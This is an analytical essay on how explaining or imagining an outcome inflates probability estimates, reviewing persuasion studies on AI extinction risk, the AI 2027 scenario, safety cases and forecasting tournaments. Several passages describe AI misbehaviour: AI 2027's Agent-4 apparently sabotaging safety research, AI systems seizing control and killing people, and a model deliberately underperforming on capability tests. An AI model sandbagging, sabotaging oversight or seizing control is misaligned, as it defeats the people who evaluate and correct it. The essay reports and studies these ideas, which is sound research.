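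Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, made the same mistake. Those who saw the first pruned tree put "all other problems" at 21.5%, while the answers of those who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as ordinary people. That is a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing failures into the right category, while the students moved about 16%. But the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing, and the two groups had only 29 mechanics in total.

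Part of the result may be a reasonable response to the instructions. The experimenters told people who saw a pruned tree that it showed three "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting, and that these probably didn't cover every possibility. A student who knew little about cars could reasonably have concluded that the omitted causes were minor. This explanation is weaker for mechanics, who already knew that ignition systems fail.

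Fischhoff and colleagues found that describing the whole tree, or some of its branches, more fully had only small effects, much smaller than the effect of removing branches. But when they split one branch into two, people judged the problems it covered to be more important. So how an explanation divides up the possibilities may affect a reader more than how much it says about each.

### Political experts and scenarios

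The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied the same problem with people who forecast politics for a living, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In one exercise, experts judged how likely Canada was to stay together or break up, at a time when Quebec might well have left. They also worked through more detailed scenarios of how each outcome could happen, and judged the probability of each scenario. Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the future of Japan.

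Imagining the scenarios made them seem more likely, including scenarios of dramatic change that the experts would otherwise have given little chance. The scenarios were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have added up to no more than one. After the exercise, the totals were often well above one, because the experts had assigned probability to new possibilities without taking enough away from the old ones.

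The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many different ideas and expect exceptions to all of them. It was weaker among hedgehogs, who explain most of what happens with one big idea. This is a problem for anyone who recommends scenarios as a cure for narrow thinking, because Tetlock had found that foxes were generally the better forecasters. Hedgehogs can dismiss a scenario that doesn't fit their big idea, but foxes can usually see how it might happen, so they raise their estimates for one believable scenario after another.

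Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found something similar when experts looked back at the Cuban missile crisis. Experts who considered the different ways the crisis could have turned violent rated a violent ending as more likely than did experts who considered violence as a single possibility. Unpacking may have improved their judgments here by counteracting hindsight bias. Whether it helps depends on whether the person had given the alternatives too little weight or too much.

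### Stories about one's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested scenarios written partly by an AI system and partly by the participant. The system helps people write about their own lives as if some event had happened. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances, and the system uses the answers to write an opening. As they continue the story, it suggests the next few words whenever they pause, and they can accept or ignore the suggestion. The suggestions mostly added concrete detail, while participants mostly added feelings and their own point of view.

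The first experiment had 1,007 participants. One group spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training. A second group read an expert's story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. A third group used the same system as the first to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment had 894 participants and the same design, but was about a cyberattack on satellites.

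Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how close people felt the risk was to their own lives and how strongly they supported policies to deal with it. The table shows how much higher the people who wrote about the risk scored than each of the other groups, in standard deviations.

| Compared with | Closeness, science funding | Closeness, satellites | Policy support, science funding | Policy support, satellites |
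|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The effect on closeness was nearly the same in both experiments. The effect on policy support was much larger for satellites than for science funding, where it was not significantly different from zero in the comparison with unrelated writing. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites, which divide people less along political lines. But the first experiment measured policy support with two questions and the second with seven, which they chose partly to leave people more room to move up the scale. Some of the difference may therefore come from the change in questions.

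In the first experiment, people who knew little about science funding changed their views more than those who knew a lot, whose support for it hardly changed. This fits the earlier finding that explaining an Expos victory seemed to affect people less if they knew a lot about baseball. The satellite experiment showed a similar but less consistent pattern.

The experiments can't show whether writing matters more than reading, because the expert stories also differed in content. The expert's story about science funding described a cure rather than a delay, and neither expert story was about the reader's own life. Adding a group that read a finished, personalised story without writing any of it would have separated the effect of taking part in the writing from the effect of reading about oneself.

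Feeling close to an event is also different from thinking it likely. A man who lives beside a volcano may feel that an eruption would affect everything he cares about, and still correctly think there is almost no chance of one this year. Similarly, writing about a failed satellite could make someone realise how much they rely on navigation and card payments, and so want the government to protect satellites, without making them think an attack any more likely. Psychologists do count likelihood among the things that can make an event feel near or far, so closeness and perceived likelihood may often rise together. But the experimenters didn't ask people how likely they thought an attack was, so we can't tell whether that happened here.

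## How much arguments about AI risk have moved people's estimates

Researchers studying arguments about AI catastrophe have often asked people how probable it is, unlike the experimenters who tested stories about satellites. They usually mean the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently take away humanity's power over its future, which people who follow the subject call "p(doom)". Most of the changes they have measured in people's estimates are small, and the largest came from people who had chosen to go and hear the argument.

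A change in someone's estimate doesn't show whether it came from good reasons or merely from following an explanation. An experimenter could separate the two by giving everyone the same facts and asking only half of them to explain how a catastrophe might follow. None of the larger studies did this, though some can rule out other causes.

### Short arguments shown to the public

One argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is roughly that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. People will also make these systems very capable, the argument continues, so the systems will gain power and eventually control the future. The page also lists counterarguments, including that AI systems may not tend to have goals incompatible with human welfare.

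*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the results of four polls in which AI Impacts, a research group, tested these arguments on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person gave a probability of extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again.

In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. Estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average. For someone starting at the average estimate of 24%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.07 would have the same effect. Even the direction is uncertain, because if the people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

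The main poll left out the counterarguments. Of the 40 people who saw them in other rounds, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many of those who lowered it still called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments caused the decreases, which is plausible, though other differences between the polls could have contributed.

This resembles counterexplanation, except that these people ended up below where they had started, while baseball followers who explained a second team's victory mostly returned to the control group's estimate for the Expos. Perhaps the counterarguments were good, or perhaps people took a list of objections as a sign that the argument was weak. A reader of the post suggested adding a reply to each objection to see whether estimates would still fall.

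One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it third most compelling of the eleven, although all eleven averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments.

AI Impacts calls this result a bit of a blow to the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. That may be too pessimistic, since people could reasonably be convinced that AI will change music without thinking that this threatens anyone. Also, with only about 45 people per argument, another poll might well rank the arguments differently.

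The argument that did worst was that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. Another reader of the post pointed out that many people had started with higher estimates, so the figure may have led them to lower their estimates. If so, their response was quite reasonable.

The control argument is still useful because its readers, like those who read the real arguments, answered the same question twice and got the same hint about what the researchers had in mind. Comparing the two groups therefore helps separate the effect of an argument's content from the effect of being polled. It doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of explaining the hypothesis, because the real arguments did both.

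AI Impacts describes the work as small and scrappy, without careful analysis or error checking, and says many answers were hard to make sense of. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Some typed a number, some used a slider and some chose a button covering a range. People with sliders changed their answers much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice. People with buttons gave lower estimates before they had read anything, perhaps because the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

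In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader notes that members of the public in the institute's survey gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. At that ratio, an answer of 5% would become about 1 in 20 million in odds. Many people evidently have no settled number in mind, so a change of a percentage point or two after reading an argument could be a real change in belief or just a slightly different guess.

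### Headlines and articles

The largest randomised experiments were three that Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some people read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity, some read about immediate harms such as bias, and others read about benefits. A control group read no headlines.

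In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rise was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's length. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, where the rise was only 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

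These ratings are not quite probabilities, because the question asked how likely it was that AI would cause "or be capable of causing" each problem. A person can think that AI could cause a catastrophe but almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added a separate question about what would happen within ten years.

In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk also raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18. Those headlines didn't explain how AI could reproduce social biases, so part of their effect may have been to make people view AI more negatively in general. In the third experiment, the rise was smaller (0.12) and not significant after the same adjustment.

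In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts. They mainly tested whether describing AI systems in human terms, for instance as thinking or deciding, affects readers' views. Among more than 700 people, it made little or no difference. Another 97 people read the researchers' "Doomsday" packet, which contained excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

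After reading the packet, these people had a less positive view of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 147,324, meaning their data were that many times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. Readers also became less confident that testing could make AI systems safe (Bayes factor 37). But the result was inconclusive for the question closest to the packet's subject, whether humans might lose control of AI.

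The result for safety testing is weaker than it looks, because people answered different questions about it before and after reading. If the second set of questions led to more pessimistic answers, confidence would appear to fall whatever people had read. A better test would be to compare the Doomsday readers with the people who read the other texts, since both groups answered the same questions. The result for AI's effect on society doesn't have this problem, because people answered the same question before and after reading.

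Both studies show that a text can change opinions about AI, and the comparison between human and neutral terms suggests that content matters more than style. Neither can show whether the explanations in the texts mattered. A study could test this by having one group read only that experts fear a catastrophe and another group also read how it might happen. Tešić and Hahn made this kind of comparison, but not with claims about AI.

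Making a threat seem closer doesn't reliably make people more alarmed. In a March 2024 experiment described by UC Merced, Anil Menon, a professor there, and a colleague had people read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read the early dates were not significantly more alarmed than those who read 2060. The stories that gave a date were otherwise much the same, so comparing them tests the effect of the date, not the explanation. The experiment also concerned jobs rather than extinction.

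People can also judge a catastrophe more likely without wanting to do anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want stronger public pressure for AI regulation, and they were testing which messages would produce it, so their results are weak evidence about how likely people think a catastrophe is.

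They also note that in various polls the share of people worried about losing control of AI has stayed around 60%, despite three years of prominent warnings. If the warnings were very persuasive, we might expect that share to have grown. But people also spent those years using AI in everyday life, which may have reassured some of them and offset any effect of the warnings.

Researchers have studied reassuring arguments much less than arguments for risk. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about AI's benefits don't explain why a catastrophe won't happen, and AI Impacts showed its counterarguments to only 40 people. No randomised study seems to have tested whether a detailed argument for safety, such as a safety case, lowers people's estimates of the risk.

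### AI experts and a vivid scenario

People who work on AI might be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each to one of four readings. The most vivid was from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. Another, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was about the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals. The third was an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about technologies other than AI. The fourth was a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, which didn't mention extinction and served as a baseline.

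The experts rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale before and after reading. Afterwards they agreed slightly less that people overstate catastrophic risks, and slightly more that AI researchers should be concerned about them. But the changes were not statistically significant, and the vivid scenario had much the same effect as the news article.

Field suggests that experts have coherent worldviews that resist change. That may be true, but the survey is too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if the difference were more than 0.8 standard deviations. The vivid scenario could have been moderately persuasive without Field detecting it.

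Some experts had objections to the material they read. One complained that it extrapolated naively from a graph, and another that it told a dramatic story without evidence. Thinking of objections while reading may protect people from the explanation effect in the same way that explaining a second outcome does.

Field also found that the experts who knew most about AI safety were the most concerned. For example, experts who were more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation, tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). Field thinks some scepticism may come from not knowing the arguments. But someone who is already worried has more reason to read about AI safety, so the correlation doesn't show that the arguments persuaded anyone.

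The news article helps rule out changes that would follow from reading anything about AI. Like the music argument, it can't show whether a change came from the content of the warnings or from the experience of following them. Survey participants also reported their agreement instead of giving probabilities, so even a clear change would have been hard to compare with the other results.

### A public event at Harvard

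In March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's views changed.

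The audience chose from seven probability ranges, assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look bigger than it was.

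The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% before the event to 28% afterwards. The changes in probability depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
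| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Twelve points is a substantial change for an hour-long event. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 would have the same effect on someone starting at 50%. Tešić and Hahn found about the same effect from short explanations, though they didn't ask about extinction and their readers hadn't chosen the subject.

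Newcomers may have been right to change their minds more, since they learned more that was new to them. But the explanation effect also seems weaker in people who know a subject well, as it was among the baseball followers, so either could explain the pattern. The pattern may also be partly an artefact, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just found the argument surprising and persuasive might have decided that they had known little about it beforehand.

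Kestin and Soares treat the increase in confidence as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs, since those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But good reasons and following an explanation can both make a person feel surer, so the increase doesn't show which was responsible.

There was no control group. An hour in a different lecture would be unlikely to make people six points more worried, so the event probably caused most of the rise. But without a second audience that heard, say, an equally skilful speaker argue that AI will be safe, we can't tell how much of the rise depended on the particular argument.

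The audience was also unusual, since people had chosen to attend and began with an average estimate of 50.5%, whereas AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the matched answers overstate the effect. Those who stayed may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously. Soares helped report the results and has an interest in showing that the talk persuades people.

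Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that learning from human writing could mean that language models understand human values better. Estimates still rose, unlike in the polls where AI Impacts listed counterarguments, probably partly because Soares could answer the objections, while the polls left them unanswered. The ten self-described experts may have found the objections more convincing than the newcomers did, but the evidence for this is weak because only two of the experts changed their estimates.

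### Months of argument between forecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which people with opposing views tried to persuade each other. This was a better test of whether an argument survives criticism than an hour with one speaker. The 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They explained their forecasts to each other and could earn money for being persuasive.

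Few people changed their minds. At the end, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. They disagreed most about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views than if they were weighing evidence like ideal Bayesians. Finding such confirmation is easier when nobody will know for decades who was right. They found that people very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which supports this explanation.

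Some arguments may also have failed to persuade simply because hardly anyone read them carefully. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, several participants recall the exchanges as slow and tiring. One often waited more than a week for a reply and thought many of the notes were hastily written. Another doubted that written comments suited such complicated subjects. According to a reader, about half the specialists dropped out.

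The institute's next project, which it called an adversarial collaboration, dealt with much of this. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

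The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's estimate fell. Some of that fall had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

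The sceptics' estimates barely changed, which is the best evidence that explanations of AI catastrophe don't automatically raise people's estimates. They spent about two working weeks on the subject and understood the arguments well enough to summarise them. Political experts' estimates had risen substantially when Philip Tetlock, who also worked on the tournament, asked them to work through scenarios about Canada. Those experts considered many possibilities without an opponent, while the sceptics started with strong views and kept explaining why the scenarios would fail. The sceptics were also less willing than the concerned group to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

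But neither project can measure the effect of explaining. Everyone had to explain their forecasts, so no comparison group read the same material and made forecasts without explaining them. Months of explaining their own views might even have made people on both sides harder to persuade. Many participants had probably heard the main arguments before, so any effect of those arguments could have happened years earlier.

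### How accurate the forecasters have been

So far, the sceptics have not predicted AI better than the other group, so their record doesn't support their resistance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the answers to the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been answered by 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more.

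AI systems reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and specialists had given it 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

One burst of progress in language models could explain all four results, so they are weaker evidence about the two groups than four separate successes would be. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

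Someone can also be wrong about how fast AI will improve and right that it won't kill everyone. But the superforecasters' low estimates presumably depended partly on expecting slow progress, so these results give them a reason to raise their estimates somewhat. They barely changed their estimates after hearing the specialists' arguments in 2022, yet the specialists were closer to the truth about the speed of progress, so resisting an explanation is no more a sign of good judgment than accepting one.

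### People who answer a scenario themselves

Nearly everyone in these studies only read or heard someone else's argument, though the forecasters also explained their own views. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small test that is closer to the original experiments on explanation. It involved 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a website where people often discuss AI risk. About half were first asked to imagine that they were president of the United States and had learned that China had made a breakthrough in AI, and to say how they would respond. Everyone then estimated the probability of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries.

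The scenario was invented, so it contained hardly any evidence about what China or the United States will really do. Any difference between the groups would therefore come mostly from thinking the scenario through, an effect the larger studies can't isolate. The study tentatively found that the crisis made cooperation seem more likely, perhaps because someone who decides to call Beijing has just thought of a way for cooperation to begin.

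But with about 21 people in each group, only a very large effect would stand out from chance. Readers of LessWrong have also usually thought about AI more than most people, and the test didn't include a question about catastrophe.

A larger study could ask all participants to explain how an AI catastrophe might happen, then have only half of them read an expert's argument. The other half would be the control group. If estimates rose more among the readers than in the control group, the readers' own explaining could not account for the difference. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, also compares the fall in belief with that in a control group.

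## How much of the force of AI catastrophe and safety arguments the effect could explain

Nobody has yet run an experiment that separates the effect of an AI argument's reasons on confidence from the effect of merely following the argument. But we can use the texts and the changes in confidence that researchers have measured to estimate roughly how much merely following an argument could matter, for both catastrophe and safety.

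### A detailed story of catastrophe

*AI 2027* is probably the most widely discussed account of an AI catastrophe. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and another author, Eli Lifland, has a very good forecasting record. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models in early 2027. By September the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has goals its makers didn't intend. Safety staff notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and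 a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company carries on, AI systems gradually take control of nearly everything, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and humans stay in charge.

AI 2027 is detailed, down to OpenBrain's revenue in 2026 ($35 billion), but its authors don't think events will unfold exactly like this. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to overtake people at every intellectual task, but that it would more likely than not happen later. They considered it plausible that progress during 2027 would be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

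In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI systems have in the story. Many of the story's authors thought there was close to a 50% chance that AI systems with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Lifland puts the chance below 50%, because keeping humans alive would require very little from such systems.

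Lifland also explains why the scenario doesn't follow the most likely event at every point. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event. In any given month it probably won't happen, but over three years there is a 67% chance that it happens at least once. A story made only of likely months would be unrealistically quiet, so the scenario had to include some events that its authors thought individually unlikely.

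A reader who finishes *AI 2027* convinced that AI will kill everyone in 2030 has therefore gone well beyond what its authors believe. At least some readers took the date in the title as a confident prediction. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog, one accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone that a year or two was left, and Kokotajlo replied that the authors' medians were later than 2027 and that his own was 2028. The title may have caused this as much as the storytelling did.

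### Whether detail exposes errors or hides them

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the AI 2027 story has more influence than it deserves and relies on narrative technique where it should rely on forecasting. He says it describes a series of ever more capable systems without explaining how anyone would build them, and switches to politics when a reader might want technical details. He also complains that it gives no probabilities for other scenarios.

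Some of this is unfair, since AI 2027 came with separate forecasts of computing power, AI goals and the speed of progress, and Marcus calls one of these a decent argument that AI could surpass human programmers by 2027. But far more people have probably read the story than the forecasts. The story also has the features that made scenarios persuasive in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. For example, the race with China gives the committee a motive for carrying on with Agent-4, and the students in the experiments thought a businessman's crime was more likely when they were given a motive for it.

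Lifland told Filan that he and his co-authors hoped a scenario would feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That is a reasonable aim if people are neglecting a real danger, but a false story can feel just as real.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* defends detail on the grounds that vague proposals hide their mistakes. While planning a later scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. They realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it. Someone who had merely called for an international agreement might never have noticed the problem.

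Readers can find mistakes in the same way. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* accepts most of the scenes but picks out three or four places where a new technology arrives without enough explanation. One question is why AI would make OpenBrain's research 50% faster in early 2026 rather than 10%. Nobody could ask this about a bare claim that AI will speed up research.

AI Futures Project is right that detail exposes errors, but detail could still make people too confident in whatever is left. The project itself warns that people who write a scenario may become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they glossed over. In a footnote, it adds that they may overestimate the scenario's likelihood because they can now imagine it so easily, and it names the simulation heuristic.

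Writing two endings is a form of counterexplanation, so it may have given the authors some protection from the effect. But both endings start from the same rapid progress, so they didn't have to explain why AI might advance slowly. The second ending may not have been a strong rival either. Lifland says the group tried for a while to write a version in which humanity had enough time to make AI safe, but couldn't make it realistic. That difficulty could be a good reason to worry, but it could also have made safety seem less likely than it is, just as an unfamiliar disease seemed less likely to people who had trouble imagining it.

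Detail also lets people compare a story with events. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed at roughly 70–90% of the speed in the story. It also lists mistaken predictions. For example, China hadn't merged its leading AI projects, and a survey hadn't shown the predicted rise in public attention to AI.

This record deserves some weight, although the authors graded it themselves. Marcus had thought it very unlikely that AI agents would make a real contribution to AI research by the end of 2025. In April 2026, staff at Anthropic estimated on average that AI made their coding about four times as fast, though the authors suspect this is too high. But the successful predictions are mostly about how capable and useful AI would become, so they are much weaker evidence that AI systems will want to take control.

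### How the authors' forecasts changed

After publication, critics found faults in the computer model behind the story's dates. In one version of the model, the length of the tasks that AI could complete became infinite within about four years, whatever the starting length. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but rejected the charge that such exercises have little value.

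This is a little like an experiment in which researchers discredit the evidence for a belief. The table shows the year by which each man gave a 50% chance of AI being at least as good as top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, except for the last row, which applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

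| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when they began the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025, after criticism of the model | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both men moved their forecasts later after the criticism, and Lifland gives the corrections as one of the reasons. But the model was never their only reason for expecting AI soon. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since December 2022, well before the model existed. Losing one of several reasons should have weakened their belief only in part, and nobody knows by how much, so it is hard to say whether they moved their forecasts far enough.

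In 2026 the authors moved their forecasts earlier again. They had new evidence, including faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete and a surge in sales of coding agents. A suspicious reader might still think they were returning to a belief they had never really abandoned, and they acknowledge that they may have chosen some of the model's later inputs with an unconscious bias towards their existing views.

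If writing the story had made its dates seem more likely, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts should both have moved towards 2027 while they wrote it. Lifland's moved seven years closer, but Kokotajlo's moved a year further away. Lifland attributes his change to early versions of the model, unexpectedly good test results and time spent around people who expected AI sooner. Some of it could still be an explanation effect, but we can't tell with two people and no control group. These forecasts are also about when powerful AI will arrive, not whether it will cause a catastrophe.

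### Safety cases

People who write a safety case also explain one outcome in detail. They start with a claim, for instance that an AI model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, and break it into smaller claims. Two of these might be that the tests covered the hardest steps and that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. They then support each smaller claim with evidence.

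Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make. The developer could argue that its systems are incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop them, that they wouldn't cause one even if they could, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider them safe. (One of the co-authors, Thomas Larsen, later helped write *AI 2027*, so the same person can explain both kinds of outcome.)

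Safety cases have been standard in some dangerous industries for decades, and AI developers have begun to use them. Google DeepMind included them in the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is similar to a safety case, and argues that the risk of the company's models helping to cause a catastrophe through sabotage was very low.

A safety case has an important advantage over a story, because its authors have to give evidence for each claim and reviewers can see which claims matter. But their task is still to explain why a system is safe. Nancy Leveson, an expert on engineering safety, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people with this goal will tend to look for evidence of safety and overlook evidence of danger.

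The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident. But the people who prepared the actual safety case widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they came to treat the work as paperwork.

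Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but mostly about common faults. A fleet with a 2% chance each year of losing an aircraft to a fire like this one has a 55% chance of going 30 years without such a loss. The safety case should have dealt with the rare dangers that the record couldn't rule out.

The Nimrod is an imperfect example of the explanation effect, because the engineers were confident before they wrote anything and Haddon-Cave also blamed incompetence and cynicism. It fits Koehler's account better, since people who had assumed the aircraft was safe judged the evidence on that assumption. Writing a safety case may not have made them more confident, but it made their belief look as if it had been tested.

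One remedy is to have the people making an argument list ways it could fail, then test each one. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein call these "defeaters" and propose that confidence in a claim should grow as engineers eliminate them. For a claim that an AI model lacks a dangerous skill, one defeater is that the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly. Another is that someone could teach it the skill later with a little extra training. Testers can try to bring about either failure.

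This is counterexplanation with evidence, so the experiments on second explanations are relevant. They suggest that asking a team for a few believable failures would be more useful than asking for a long list, because a team that struggles to fill the list might wrongly conclude that the system is safe. It would also help if people from outside the company looked for the failures, because they haven't spent months explaining why nothing will go wrong.

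### An argument that AI would respect human property

Some detailed arguments for safety concern AI in general. Filan summarises one by Guive Assadi, who thinks that humans could live safely alongside far more capable AI. Assadi expects that many AI systems with different goals will have to trade with each other, so they will need something like property rights. If people include them in the existing human property system, the AI systems will have a reason to preserve it. An AI that killed humans and took their belongings would risk more capable AI systems later doing the same to it.

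Lifland objects that intelligence may have a limit, and AI systems that reach it would have no successors to fear. Lifland also argues that if progress is very fast, one government or company might gain enough power to decide everything before any such system of trade develops. Filan replies that it might take a very long time to reach the limits of intelligence, but agrees that Lifland's view makes more sense if everything happens at once.

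Assadi's argument describes a believable way to reach a good outcome, as *AI 2027* does for a bad one, and a reader should treat the two alike. The argument depends on several assumptions, including that many AI systems exist, that they expect to have successors, and that people give them property early enough. Any of these could be false. But AI could also be safe for other reasons, for example because developers give it the right goals, so the argument's weak points don't show that a good outcome is unlikely.

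### Splitting an outcome into too many steps

A story can't be more probable than its least probable step, so critics of *AI 2027* have good reason to call the scenario as a whole improbable. The NESS's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) judges the full scenario unlikely but calls its basic elements individually plausible. This reasoning is easy to take too far, however.

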